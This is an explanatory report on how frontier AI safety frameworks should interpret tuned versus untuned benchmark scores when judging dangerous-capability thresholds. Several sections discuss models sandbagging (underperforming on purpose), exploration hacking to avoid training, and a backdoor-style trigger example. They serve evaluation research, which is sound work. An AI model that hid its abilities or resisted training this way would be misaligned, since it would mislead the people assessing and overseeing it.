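# How AI safety frameworks should treat scores from models tuned on a benchmark

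## Capability thresholds, benchmark scores and tuning

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out in advance which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are the most capable models of the day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published such a framework.

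Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also lists thresholds that quantify the likelihood or severity of harm, and thresholds based on the computing power used in training. The Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability as only an indirect proxy for risk. How much harm a model can do also depends on who is using it and what other resources they have.

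Developers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold partly by its benchmark scores, which are its results on fixed sets of test tasks. Those scores depend on how well the model's training happened to prepare it for the test. A developer can usually raise them by first training the model on practice examples, but people disagree about what the higher scores mean.

### OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology

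OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. For the High level, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and help counts only if it goes beyond what that person could do with the tools of 2021, which excludes facts already available through a search engine.

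Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI may not release it without safeguards against misuse. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to people the company trusts. OpenAI must also have security controls in place during development. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

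OpenAI uses these levels in its system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that developers publish alongside their models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's first model at Critical in cybersecurity.

### Why developers test proxies

Nobody can test the High threshold directly, since that would mean giving a novice a model and seeing whether they could make a weapon with it. Developers instead use proxy benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that stand in for activities too harmful or unlawful to test. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information across five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. Public benchmarks also serve as proxies. The Frontier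 Model Forum names LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers knowledge that might interest a malicious actor.

Results on a proxy task can differ greatly from results on the real task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes two studies that show this. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial with 153 participants doing laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage task. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and models have improved since, but a gain in written protocols is still weak evidence of a gain in laboratory work.

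A proxy can still be informative if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task, a condition set out in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Suppose a novice cannot make a pathogen without expert help in troubleshooting cell cultures. A very low troubleshooting score is then reassuring, because the model cannot provide that help. A high score shows much less, because the novice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The argument fails if the weapon can be made some other way that does not require the proxy skill. According to *Declare and Justify*, evaluators with enough domain knowledge might be able to rule that out for human misuse, but there is no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own.

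A benchmark score rarely decides alone whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and include expert attempts to misuse the model, wet-lab studies and assessments by outside evaluators. The committee is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. But if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, it may recommend no further action, so low scores can limit how much more evidence is collected.

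### Training splits, fine-tuning and elicitation

Machine learning benchmarks traditionally have two parts, a training split and a held-out test that the model has not trained on. "Held-out test" can also mean a separate benchmark used in the same way. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule that anything is allowed on the training set and the test set determines the ranking. The division works because a model that has memorised the training questions cannot necessarily answer new ones.

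Language models complicate this arrangement because most of their training happens before anyone picks a benchmark. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying good answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more frequent. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a long internal chain of thought before they reply. The two methods can produce different kinds of gains. Supervised examples can add facts the model lacked,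 whereas reinforcement learning has to start from attempts the model can already make, even if long training takes it well past them.

Task-specific tuning applies either method to examples of the kind of task on the test. The examples need not come from the benchmark being tested. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is distributed with an auxiliary training set of roughly 100,000 questions from the training splits of other multiple-choice benchmarks. A tuned score is a model's result on a held-out test after task-specific tuning, and an untuned score is its result without that tuning.

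Tuning is one form of elicitation, which is any effort to bring out a model's full ability. Models often score below what they can do. A model may have the chemistry knowledge a question requires but give its answer in a format the grader rejects, lack a calculator, or stop too early. Latent capability is ability that a model already has but that appears only once such an obstacle is removed. The simplest remedy is prompting, such as showing the model a few worked examples or instructing it to reason step by step. Evaluators can also give it tools and a scaffold, which is software that lets a model search, run code and retry over many steps. They can allow more computation so that it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Fine-tuning goes further than these methods because it changes the model itself.

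A model trained to decline questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers. Developers therefore often test a helpful-only model, an internal version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls these "low-refusal models", explains that even attackers with few resources can get round refusals by using prompts designed to defeat them or basic fine-tuning. Removing refusals does not give a model practice on the relevant tasks, so a helpful-only model without that practice still produces an untuned score. The label "helpful-only" in a system card does not show that the developer has done both.

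No amount of elicitation guarantees that a test has found everything a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time effort as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. A common way to allow for ability that the test missed is to keep a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold.

### Tuning, training on the test task, and contamination

Arguments about tuned scores often run together practices that differ a good deal in how acceptable they are.

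Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training split is legitimate, since that is what the split is for. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) labels it "not contamination" and reserves the label "cheating" for fine-tuning on the test split. Developers should disclose this tuning, however, because the resulting score is not comparable with that of a model that was not trained on the split. OpenAI's o3, for instance, was trained on part of the public training set of ARC-AGI puzzles before it achieved its well-known result on that benchmark.

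Training on the test task is broader and much harder to spot. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines it as any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training, short of using the test data. Some developers mix question-and-answer material into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like downstream tasks such as question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mixtures of training data by checking which ones did well on benchmarks, so the benchmarks influenced the models even if the data contained no practice questions. The three researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable. These practices still make scores harder to interpret, because most developers do not publish their pretraining data, and a supposedly untuned model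 may already have trained extensively on similar tasks.

Contamination is a fault in which the training data includes actual test questions or answers, so a model can score by recall. It can happen unintentionally, as when a developer collects web text that includes the benchmark. Filters that look for matching strings miss some cases. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how paraphrased test items get past these filters, and how test content can arrive indirectly through datasets derived from the benchmark.

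*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) follows earlier work in using "task contamination" to mean that a benchmark's training examples appear in pretraining data, which this report calls training on the test task. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. So even permitted practice can change what a test measures if there is enough of it.

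### Rule-in and rule-out claims

A rule-out claim is that a model is below a capability threshold, and a rule-in claim is that it has reached one. A single test may support one of these claims but not the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a worked example. An imaginary developer gives its model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% will be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, since picking the right option is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for further testing.

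Rule-out claims are harder to support than they look, partly because they require many trials. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* finds that several widely cited negative results rest on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs 29 straight failures to exclude a success rate of 10% at the usual 95% confidence, and 299 to exclude a rate of 1%.

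More trials, however, reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the prompt was poor or the model lacked a tool it needed, 299 failures show that it fails under those conditions, but not what a better-equipped user would get from it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about the hardest case, a state whose resources and specialised expertise evaluators may be unable to match.

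Errors in the two claims also have different consequences. If a rule-out claim is false, the developer releases a model with a dangerous ability and without the safeguards meant for it. A developer that has published the weights cannot take them back. If a rule-in claim is false, the developer builds safeguards the model did not need, which cost money, cause delay and probably make the model refuse some biologists' legitimate questions. The Frontier Model Forum judges that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra tests, and says developers may therefore err towards testing more models.

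Developers can also act without making either claim. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI decided to treat that product as High in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice. The decision was a precaution, not a finding that the model had reached the threshold.

### Where a tuned score fits

To extend the STREAM example with invented numbers, suppose the model scores 52% untuned and 68% after tuning on similar questions. Only the untuned score supports a rule-out claim.

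Tuning may have raised the score from 52% to 68% by drawing out an ability the model already had, in which case 52% understated that ability and the rule-out claim was wrong. Tuning may instead have taught the model something new. The model as released would then lack the ability, but anyone able to fine-tune it might be able to add it, so whether the ability can be ruled out depends on who has that access. Or the model may have learned a quirk of the questions, such as a tendency for the longest option to be correct, in which case 68% overstates how much it could help anyone in a laboratory. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a mixture is quite possible.

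To tell whether a score overstates or understates what a model can do, an outside reader needs to know at least whether the model was trained for the test, on what data and how much, which version was tested, and what it scored before that training. This information is often missing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that none gave full details of elicitation. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most models come with no public figures on contamination, the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders cannot measure it directly without the training data.

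## What a tuned score can prove in principle

A developer that discloses all of this still has to argue from the scores to a claim about how dangerous the model is. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, breaks that argument into steps and looks for those that could fail.

### From a test score to a bound on risk

Redwood defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on some measure of the harm a model will do in a particular deployment. The developer starts with a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) the model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task, elicits the strongest performance it can on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the risk metric. Tuning improves only the elicitation step, so it cannot make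 up for a poor proxy.

Elicitation can aim to bound what human misusers could do with a model, or what the model itself might do once deployed. For human misuse, a red team attempts the harm under controlled conditions, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people and probably more skill than the likely pool of lone terrorists. Comparing the team with likely misusers does not bound what the model itself might do, because the model may have scored badly on purpose (sandbagging) or may meet situations after release that bring out behaviour the test did not.

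Either bound holds only while the deployment stays the same. People keep finding better scaffolds and tuning methods, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers has to repeat its tests periodically. A developer that has published the weights can also repeat them, but it can no longer do much about a bad result. Redwood also doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the whole machine learning research community.

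*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* rejects a general upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out everything a model can do. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a type of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The disagreement with Redwood is much smaller for misuse, where evaluators only have to match what human attackers could elicit. The paper accepts that evaluators might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning.

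### Why tuning should remove underperformance

Redwood lists several reasons why a model might score below its ability even if it does not refuse. It might sandbag, retain some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how a human would respond instead of using the approach that works best for it.

Training a helpful-only model probably removes habits that show up across many tasks. A general aversion to harm, for example, should disappear if the training includes a few dangerous requests. But sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tests could survive, because the model might never do it during helpful-only training. Redwood judged that models at the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging, in which case prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. That judgement needs new evidence for each generation of models.

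Task-specific tuning is the remedy if a developer cannot rule sandbagging out. The case for it depends on a chain of claims:

- A model that underperforms on the held-out test also underperforms on the training examples.
- The training signal penalises underperformance, through a lower reward or a higher loss (the measure of error that training reduces).
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

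If every link holds, the tuned score should be close to what the model can really do. There is also reason to expect a small amount of tuning to be enough, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", and developers can remove refusals with very few examples. Redwood extends the argument to underperformance in general. If a model does well in deployment and badly on a similar test, only a little information distinguishes the two situations, perhaps the wording of the question and some cues about the setting, so a small change to the weights might close the gap in performance. Redwood presents this account of what training does as plausible but not established.

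### Where the argument can fail

Training and test examples are most likely to show the same underperformance when there are many examples and the developer splits them at random. Dangerous tasks are scarce, though. Redwood imagines a developer with ten of them, five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion between AI systems, and the model does badly on it. The model may be unable to collude, or it may sandbag on that task alone, in which case training on the other five would not have changed its behaviour. Human demonstrations are also expensive, so a developer may not be able to afford enough of them even where the tasks exist.

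Developers sometimes deliberately make the training set different from the test set, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. Redwood's example is a model that misbehaves whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that from direct training, so its success afterwards would be weak evidence of what it could do before. Making the training examples less like the test reduces this risk but makes the model more likely to keep sandbagging on the test. No amount of overlap removes both problems, which is one reason a single tuned score is hard to interpret.

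Another weak point is the quality of the demonstrations. If a model's best strategy is better than anything a human demonstrator would do, imitating the human can lower its score. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training such an agent to work like a person might remove a strategy that suits it. Because the tuned score may be lower than the untuned one, a cautious developer would report both and use the higher one for a rule-out claim.

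Reinforcement learning does not rely on imitation, but the grader must be able to recognise good work. A model could also avoid trying the strategies that would succeed, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood thinks human overseers could often counter it by proposing strategies and checking that the model follows them.

These worries are mostly conceptual, but researchers can test some of them by training models to hide an ability and then trying to recover it, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Most of the worries would make a tuned score too low. Training directly on the tested skill can instead make the score overstate what the model could do before tuning, as in the GPT-2 example. Redwood's chain of claims is about removing underperformance and does not cover scores that are too high.

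### Obstacles, new skill and benchmark fit

Tuning can raise a model's score in three ways, and a single gain can combine them. It can remove obstacles to using a skill the model already has, which is elicitation in the strict sense. It can teach the model a new skill. It can also fit the model to the benchmark alone, which is neither elicitation nor teaching because the model gets no better at anything outside the test.

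The line between eliciting and teaching depends on what it means for a model to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of action, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output. They identify attempts by how the output varies with the input, without assuming that the model literally tries. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign.

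Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability allows for different prompts and settings, so a better prompt reveals a capability the model already had. Tuning, however, changes the weights and, in their view, produces a new model. Strictly speaking, a tuned score therefore measures the new model, though it can still be indirect evidence about the old one. If tuning makes a model succeed with very little computation compared with its original training, the model probably had the ability already. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computation required could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

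*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Under that definition, even an ability that would appear after training on ten examples could count as absent. The definition suits a threat model in which nobody can tune the model, but it could mislead a developer about to publish the weights.

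*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the range of behaviour it can produce in practice within a limited number of attempts. Elicitation makes behaviour within that range more common, while creation extends the range. The training method does not determine which of the two happens. Supervised tuning on a stronger model's answers can teach a weaker model behaviour it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model could already produce.

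Their mathematics shows how amplification alone can produce a large jump. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, the relative probability of two answers, *a* and *b*, after ideal training is

log[q(a)/q(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + (Rₐ − R_b)/β

where *p* is the original probability, *q* the new one, *R* the reward for each answer and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gave wrong answer *b* 100 times as often as right answer *a*. The first term on the right is then about −4.6, and *a* becomes the more common answer once its reward advantage exceeds 4.6β. The model's most frequent answer switches from wrong to right, although it could produce the right one all along.

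A simple check is to sample the untuned model many times. If correct solutions appear occasionally, tuning has probably amplified them. The check works for tasks with long, open-ended answers but is useless for multiple-choice questions, since ten random guesses among four options will include the right one about 94% of the time.

A more precise measure comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They measure how much usable information a model absorbs from its tuning data. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's prediction. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost under the finished model:

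EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final loss on held-out examples)

Excess description length (EDL) is about zero if the labels are random, because nothing carries over to new examples. When training elicits a skill the model already has, a small total EDL accompanies a large improvement, and each additional example adds less EDL than the one before. Teaching a new skill requires a larger total, and the amount added per example may rise for a while as the model puts together the pieces of the skill. Models learn new answer formats quickly, so the early gain from learning a format can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

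They also explain that the distinction matters for safety because a latent and an absent capability can produce identical untuned scores, yet someone with few resources may be able to unlock the latent one with little data. Teaching a model the absent one requires more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict. For a safety decision, the exact border between eliciting and teaching matters less than how much data and computation the tuning used. If a developer reports a tuned score without those amounts, readers can't tell how easily others could repeat the tuning.

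None of this detects benchmark fit. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not how the model achieves it, so a shortcut that works on both the training split and the held-out test counts as learning. In a real case described by Harding and Sharadin, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as looking for shared words. When researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped.

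### Whether a misuser could do the same tuning

When tuning on a benchmark raises a model's score, the part of the gain that comes from fitting the benchmark itself is irrelevant to risk under any threat model. Whether the rest of the gain is relevant depends on who can change the model and how.

If the weights are public, any gain in score from removing obstacles counts in full. A gain from teaching the model a new skill counts if a realistic misuser could teach it too, which depends mainly on whether they can get the data. They can download a published training split or generate examples with another model. If the tuning depended on thousands of answers from contracted specialists, the tuned score may be higher than a small group could reach. But a misuser may not need to do the tuning, because one skilled team could share its tuned version with everyone.

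When a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, customers supply the examples and the developer keeps the weights. The same two parts of the gain count, within the limits the service sets. The developer can screen training data, restrict the available methods and close accounts, so a taught skill counts only if its training examples would get past those controls. A rule-out claim for such a service therefore depends on the controls as well as the model.

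If outsiders can only prompt the model, an obstacle to its performance matters when a better prompt or scaffold could overcome it. A missing skill that would normally require new weights mostly does not matter, unless the model can learn it from material in the prompt or someone steals the weights. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests a safety margin for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

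*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, grades developers partly on whether their elicitation matches what threat actors could achieve. This standard works less well for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator found. Evaluators also cannot tune for an attack nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

### An invented example

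Suppose a developer sets an indicative threshold of 60% on a proxy benchmark for laboratory troubleshooting. Its model scores 45% on 100 held-out questions before tuning, and 68% on the same questions after tuning on the training split. The numbers here and in the table below are invented.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the tuned score this is √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either way, so it runs from 59% to 77%. The untuned score's interval runs from 35% to 55%. Tuning almost certainly raised the score, but the tuned result does not quite show that the model is above 60%, though the same score on 150 questions would.

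*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this formula is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Here the Wilson interval is 58% to 76%, close to the original. Related questions are a bigger concern, because if several of the 100 are about the same experiment, they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error.

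To find out where the 23 points came from, the developer can run two more tests. It can tune a weaker reference model, one that clearly lacks the skill, on the same data. It can also give the main model a fresh benchmark of the same skill, with different authors and a different format, before and after tuning. The results might look like this:

| Main source of the gain | Reference model on the original test | Main model on the fresh benchmark |
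|---|---|---|
| Removed obstacles | 30% → 34% | 46% → 67% |
| Newly taught skill | 30% → 50% | 46% → 66% |
| Benchmark fit | 30% → 51% | 46% → 47% |

If the reference model barely improves, the main model must have contributed something beyond the data. If it improves about as much as the main model, the data probably supplied the gain, and the fresh benchmark shows whether that gain was skill or only fit to the original benchmark.

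Neither test is decisive. A stronger model may learn faster from the same examples, which would look like latent capability. The fresh benchmark can also mislead if the developer looks only at the gain. Suppose the main model scores 67% on it both before and after tuning. Benchmark fit would also produce no gain there, but it is more likely that the model had the skill all along and the first benchmark's format hid it. With only 100 questions per test, the error on a difference between two gains is roughly 19 points either way if each score is a separate sample. Comparing answers question by question would reduce that error, but several hundred questions would be much safer.

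### What each result supports

The developer in the example has an untuned score below the threshold and a tuned score above it. If it plans to publish the weights, it cannot make a rule-out claim unless it can show that the gain came from fitting the benchmark or that no realistic misuser could repeat the tuning. If it will only let users prompt the model, it might still be able to make the claim, provided the extra tests suggest that the tuning taught the model a new skill.

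A tuned score must also be far enough below the threshold to rule out a true score that reaches it. On 100 questions, a score of 55% would not rule out a true score of 60%, while a score of 50% just would, before adding any safety margin for better methods developed later. The table covers the four possible results, but only for the skill that the proxy benchmark measures. A claim about the capability threshold also depends on how well the proxy represents the danger.

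| Result | Rule-out claim | Rule-in claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, below threshold | Weak support, limited to users who cannot tune the model and cannot prompt it better than the evaluators did | No support |
| Untuned, above threshold | No support | Strong support, unless contamination or earlier training on the test task explains the score |
| Tuned, below threshold | The strongest support available, if the tuning worked and at least matched what a misuser could do | No support |
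| Tuned, above threshold | No support where misusers could repeat the tuning; possible support where they can only prompt | Support for the tuned model once the developer has excluded benchmark fit, and for the original model only if tuning removed obstacles |

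## Experiments that give every model the same tuning

One check in the invented example was to tune a second model on the same data and compare the gains. Three linked studies have done this with real models, up to 61 at a time, to compare the models fairly. They used tasks such as school mathematics and medical diagnosis, so none measured a dangerous capability, but they show how much an untuned score can depend on a model's earlier training.

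### Why newer models scored higher

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' technical reports began to mention practice material in pretraining. They wanted to know whether the newer models were better or had just practiced more on the kind of question in the test.

The study covered 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that makes them follow instructions. The smallest had 70 million weights and the largest 70 billion. Each took two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need several steps. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) its pretraining took, as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. They then fitted this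 equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C its pretraining compute and r the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. In the equation, a model guesses until log C reaches cₑ, after which its accuracy rises linearly with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. The last term, ε, is random noise.

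The newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned all 56 models on the same data, using MMLU's auxiliary training set for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two other collections for GSM8K. After this tuning, the estimated difference on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained the most, and some that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points. Newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on similar data.

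The tuning settings might have suited older models better. To check, the researchers repeated the MMLU comparison and let only the newer models use whichever learning rate (the size of each training step) gave them the highest score. The difference was still about half a point.

They also recreated the gap between newer and older models using only older ones. They tuned the larger models on the task data and compared them with the untuned originals. The tuned group led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. This was slightly more than the newer models' actual lead, perhaps because not every newer model had trained on the test task. When both groups then received further tuning, the lead fell to 0.6 points. A simple classifier given only compute and GSM8K accuracy could tell older models from newer ones 74% of the time. Once the older models had been tuned, its accuracy was 52.5%, little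 better than chance.

This is strong evidence that practice explains the newer models' lead on these two benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about what the older models could do before tuning. Tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model something new, so equal scores afterward do not show that the ability was already latent. The causal argument assumes that the tuning was long enough for further practice to add nothing, and that practice after pretraining has the same effect as practice during it.

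### Knowledge and answer format

Two other benchmarks help explain what the newer models had been trained to do. ARC Challenge asks school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. Evaluators usually score both by the "cloze" method, in which the prompt doesn't list the answer options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most likely one as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones when scored this way.

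Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then put the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists four options and asks the model to pick one. Newer models now led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Tuning every model on MMLU's auxiliary questions removed nearly all of that lead, although those questions came from other benchmarks. Switching MMLU itself to cloze scoring also cut the newer models' lead on that benchmark, from about 7 points to less than 1.

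The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily have more knowledge. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, since a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats.

The same thing could happen on a multiple-choice proxy benchmark, such as the troubleshooting test in the STREAM example. A model could score near chance because it handles lettered options badly, but still give a useful answer when asked the question in ordinary words. A rule-out claim based on that score would be wrong. Evaluators may be able to catch this without tuning by scoring the same questions in a second format.

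Tuning works less well when the practice questions differ from the test. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most questions in the tuning data had four options, and the researchers suspected that this had given the models no practice at choosing the later letters. When they cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and it was no longer statistically significant. On the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, tuning reduced the lead only from 1.6 points to 1.3. Those problems contain much more typeset mathematics than the tuning data did. Even a tuned score can understate a model's ability if the tuning data differs from the test in details such as the number of options.

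### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models all score near chance and larger ones abruptly do better, a pattern that researchers call emergence. In the equation above, this happens at cₑ. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how cₑ changed as they tuned the older models. On MMLU, it fell about 23-fold, from 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs to 5.6 × 10²⁰, after 64,000 practice questions. That is roughly the difference between a model with 6.9 billion weights and one with 410 million. On GSM8K, cₑ fell about 17-fold, but this took 320,000 examples.

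Tuning also made the scores easier to predict from compute. A straight-line fit of MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before tuning and 95% afterwards. The jump on MMLU remained even when the three researchers used the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives to each answer. Other researchers had attributed emergence to all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress.

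This matters for any capability threshold meant to give early warning. A developer that tests a series of increasingly large models without tuning may see several scores at chance and then, without warning, one above the threshold. If it had tuned the same models, their scores might have risen steadily, giving it a trend to extrapolate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that trends fitted to specialised, tuned models may be preferable for purposes such as safety.

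Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to turn the effect into a forecast. Part of their motive was that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception or help with biological weapons. They took versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved at different stages of pretraining, and tuned each on varying amounts of task data. The more data they used, the weaker a model could be and still show the ability. They described this shift with the equation

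E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the results. (C here is not compute.) Reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives a forecast for models that nobody has tuned.

Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the point of emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, they needed about half. The forecasts therefore give short notice of a new ability. For abilities that have already begun to appear, Snell and colleagues cite an OpenAI forecast made from models with a thousandth of the compute. They also predicted that the Llama 2 models, which solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS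 benchmark, would begin to solve them at around 325 billion weights. They could not test this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

The point a developer needs to predict depends on who can tune the model. If outsiders can only prompt it, tuning smaller models may help the developer predict when an untuned model will gain the ability. If the weights are public, a much smaller model may already have the ability once tuned, so its tuned score measures the present risk.

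*No Second Run* (2026), a more recent report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the pretraining of a larger model, with 30 billion weights, on 11.8 trillion tokens. The developers regularly saved a copy, tuned it lightly on mathematics, science, code and following instructions, and tested it. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average untuned score stayed near 61 while the average tuned score rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Later in the run, untuned scores levelled off again while tuned scores rose from 70.5 to 72.9.

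The copies also ranked in a different order by tuned score than by untuned score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, was 0.80 for one group of copies and 0.44 for another. The developers tuned each copy only once and used different sets of benchmarks for the two averages, so small differences could be noise. Even so, an untuned score that stays flat during further pretraining is poor evidence that the pretraining has added nothing.

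### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned equal tuning into a general method called train-before-test. They applied it to 61 models of up to 14 billion weights and 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 training examples. They tuned each model on each benchmark's training split at three learning rates and chose the best version using separate validation questions. Where tuning did not help, they kept the untuned score. To save computation, they used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

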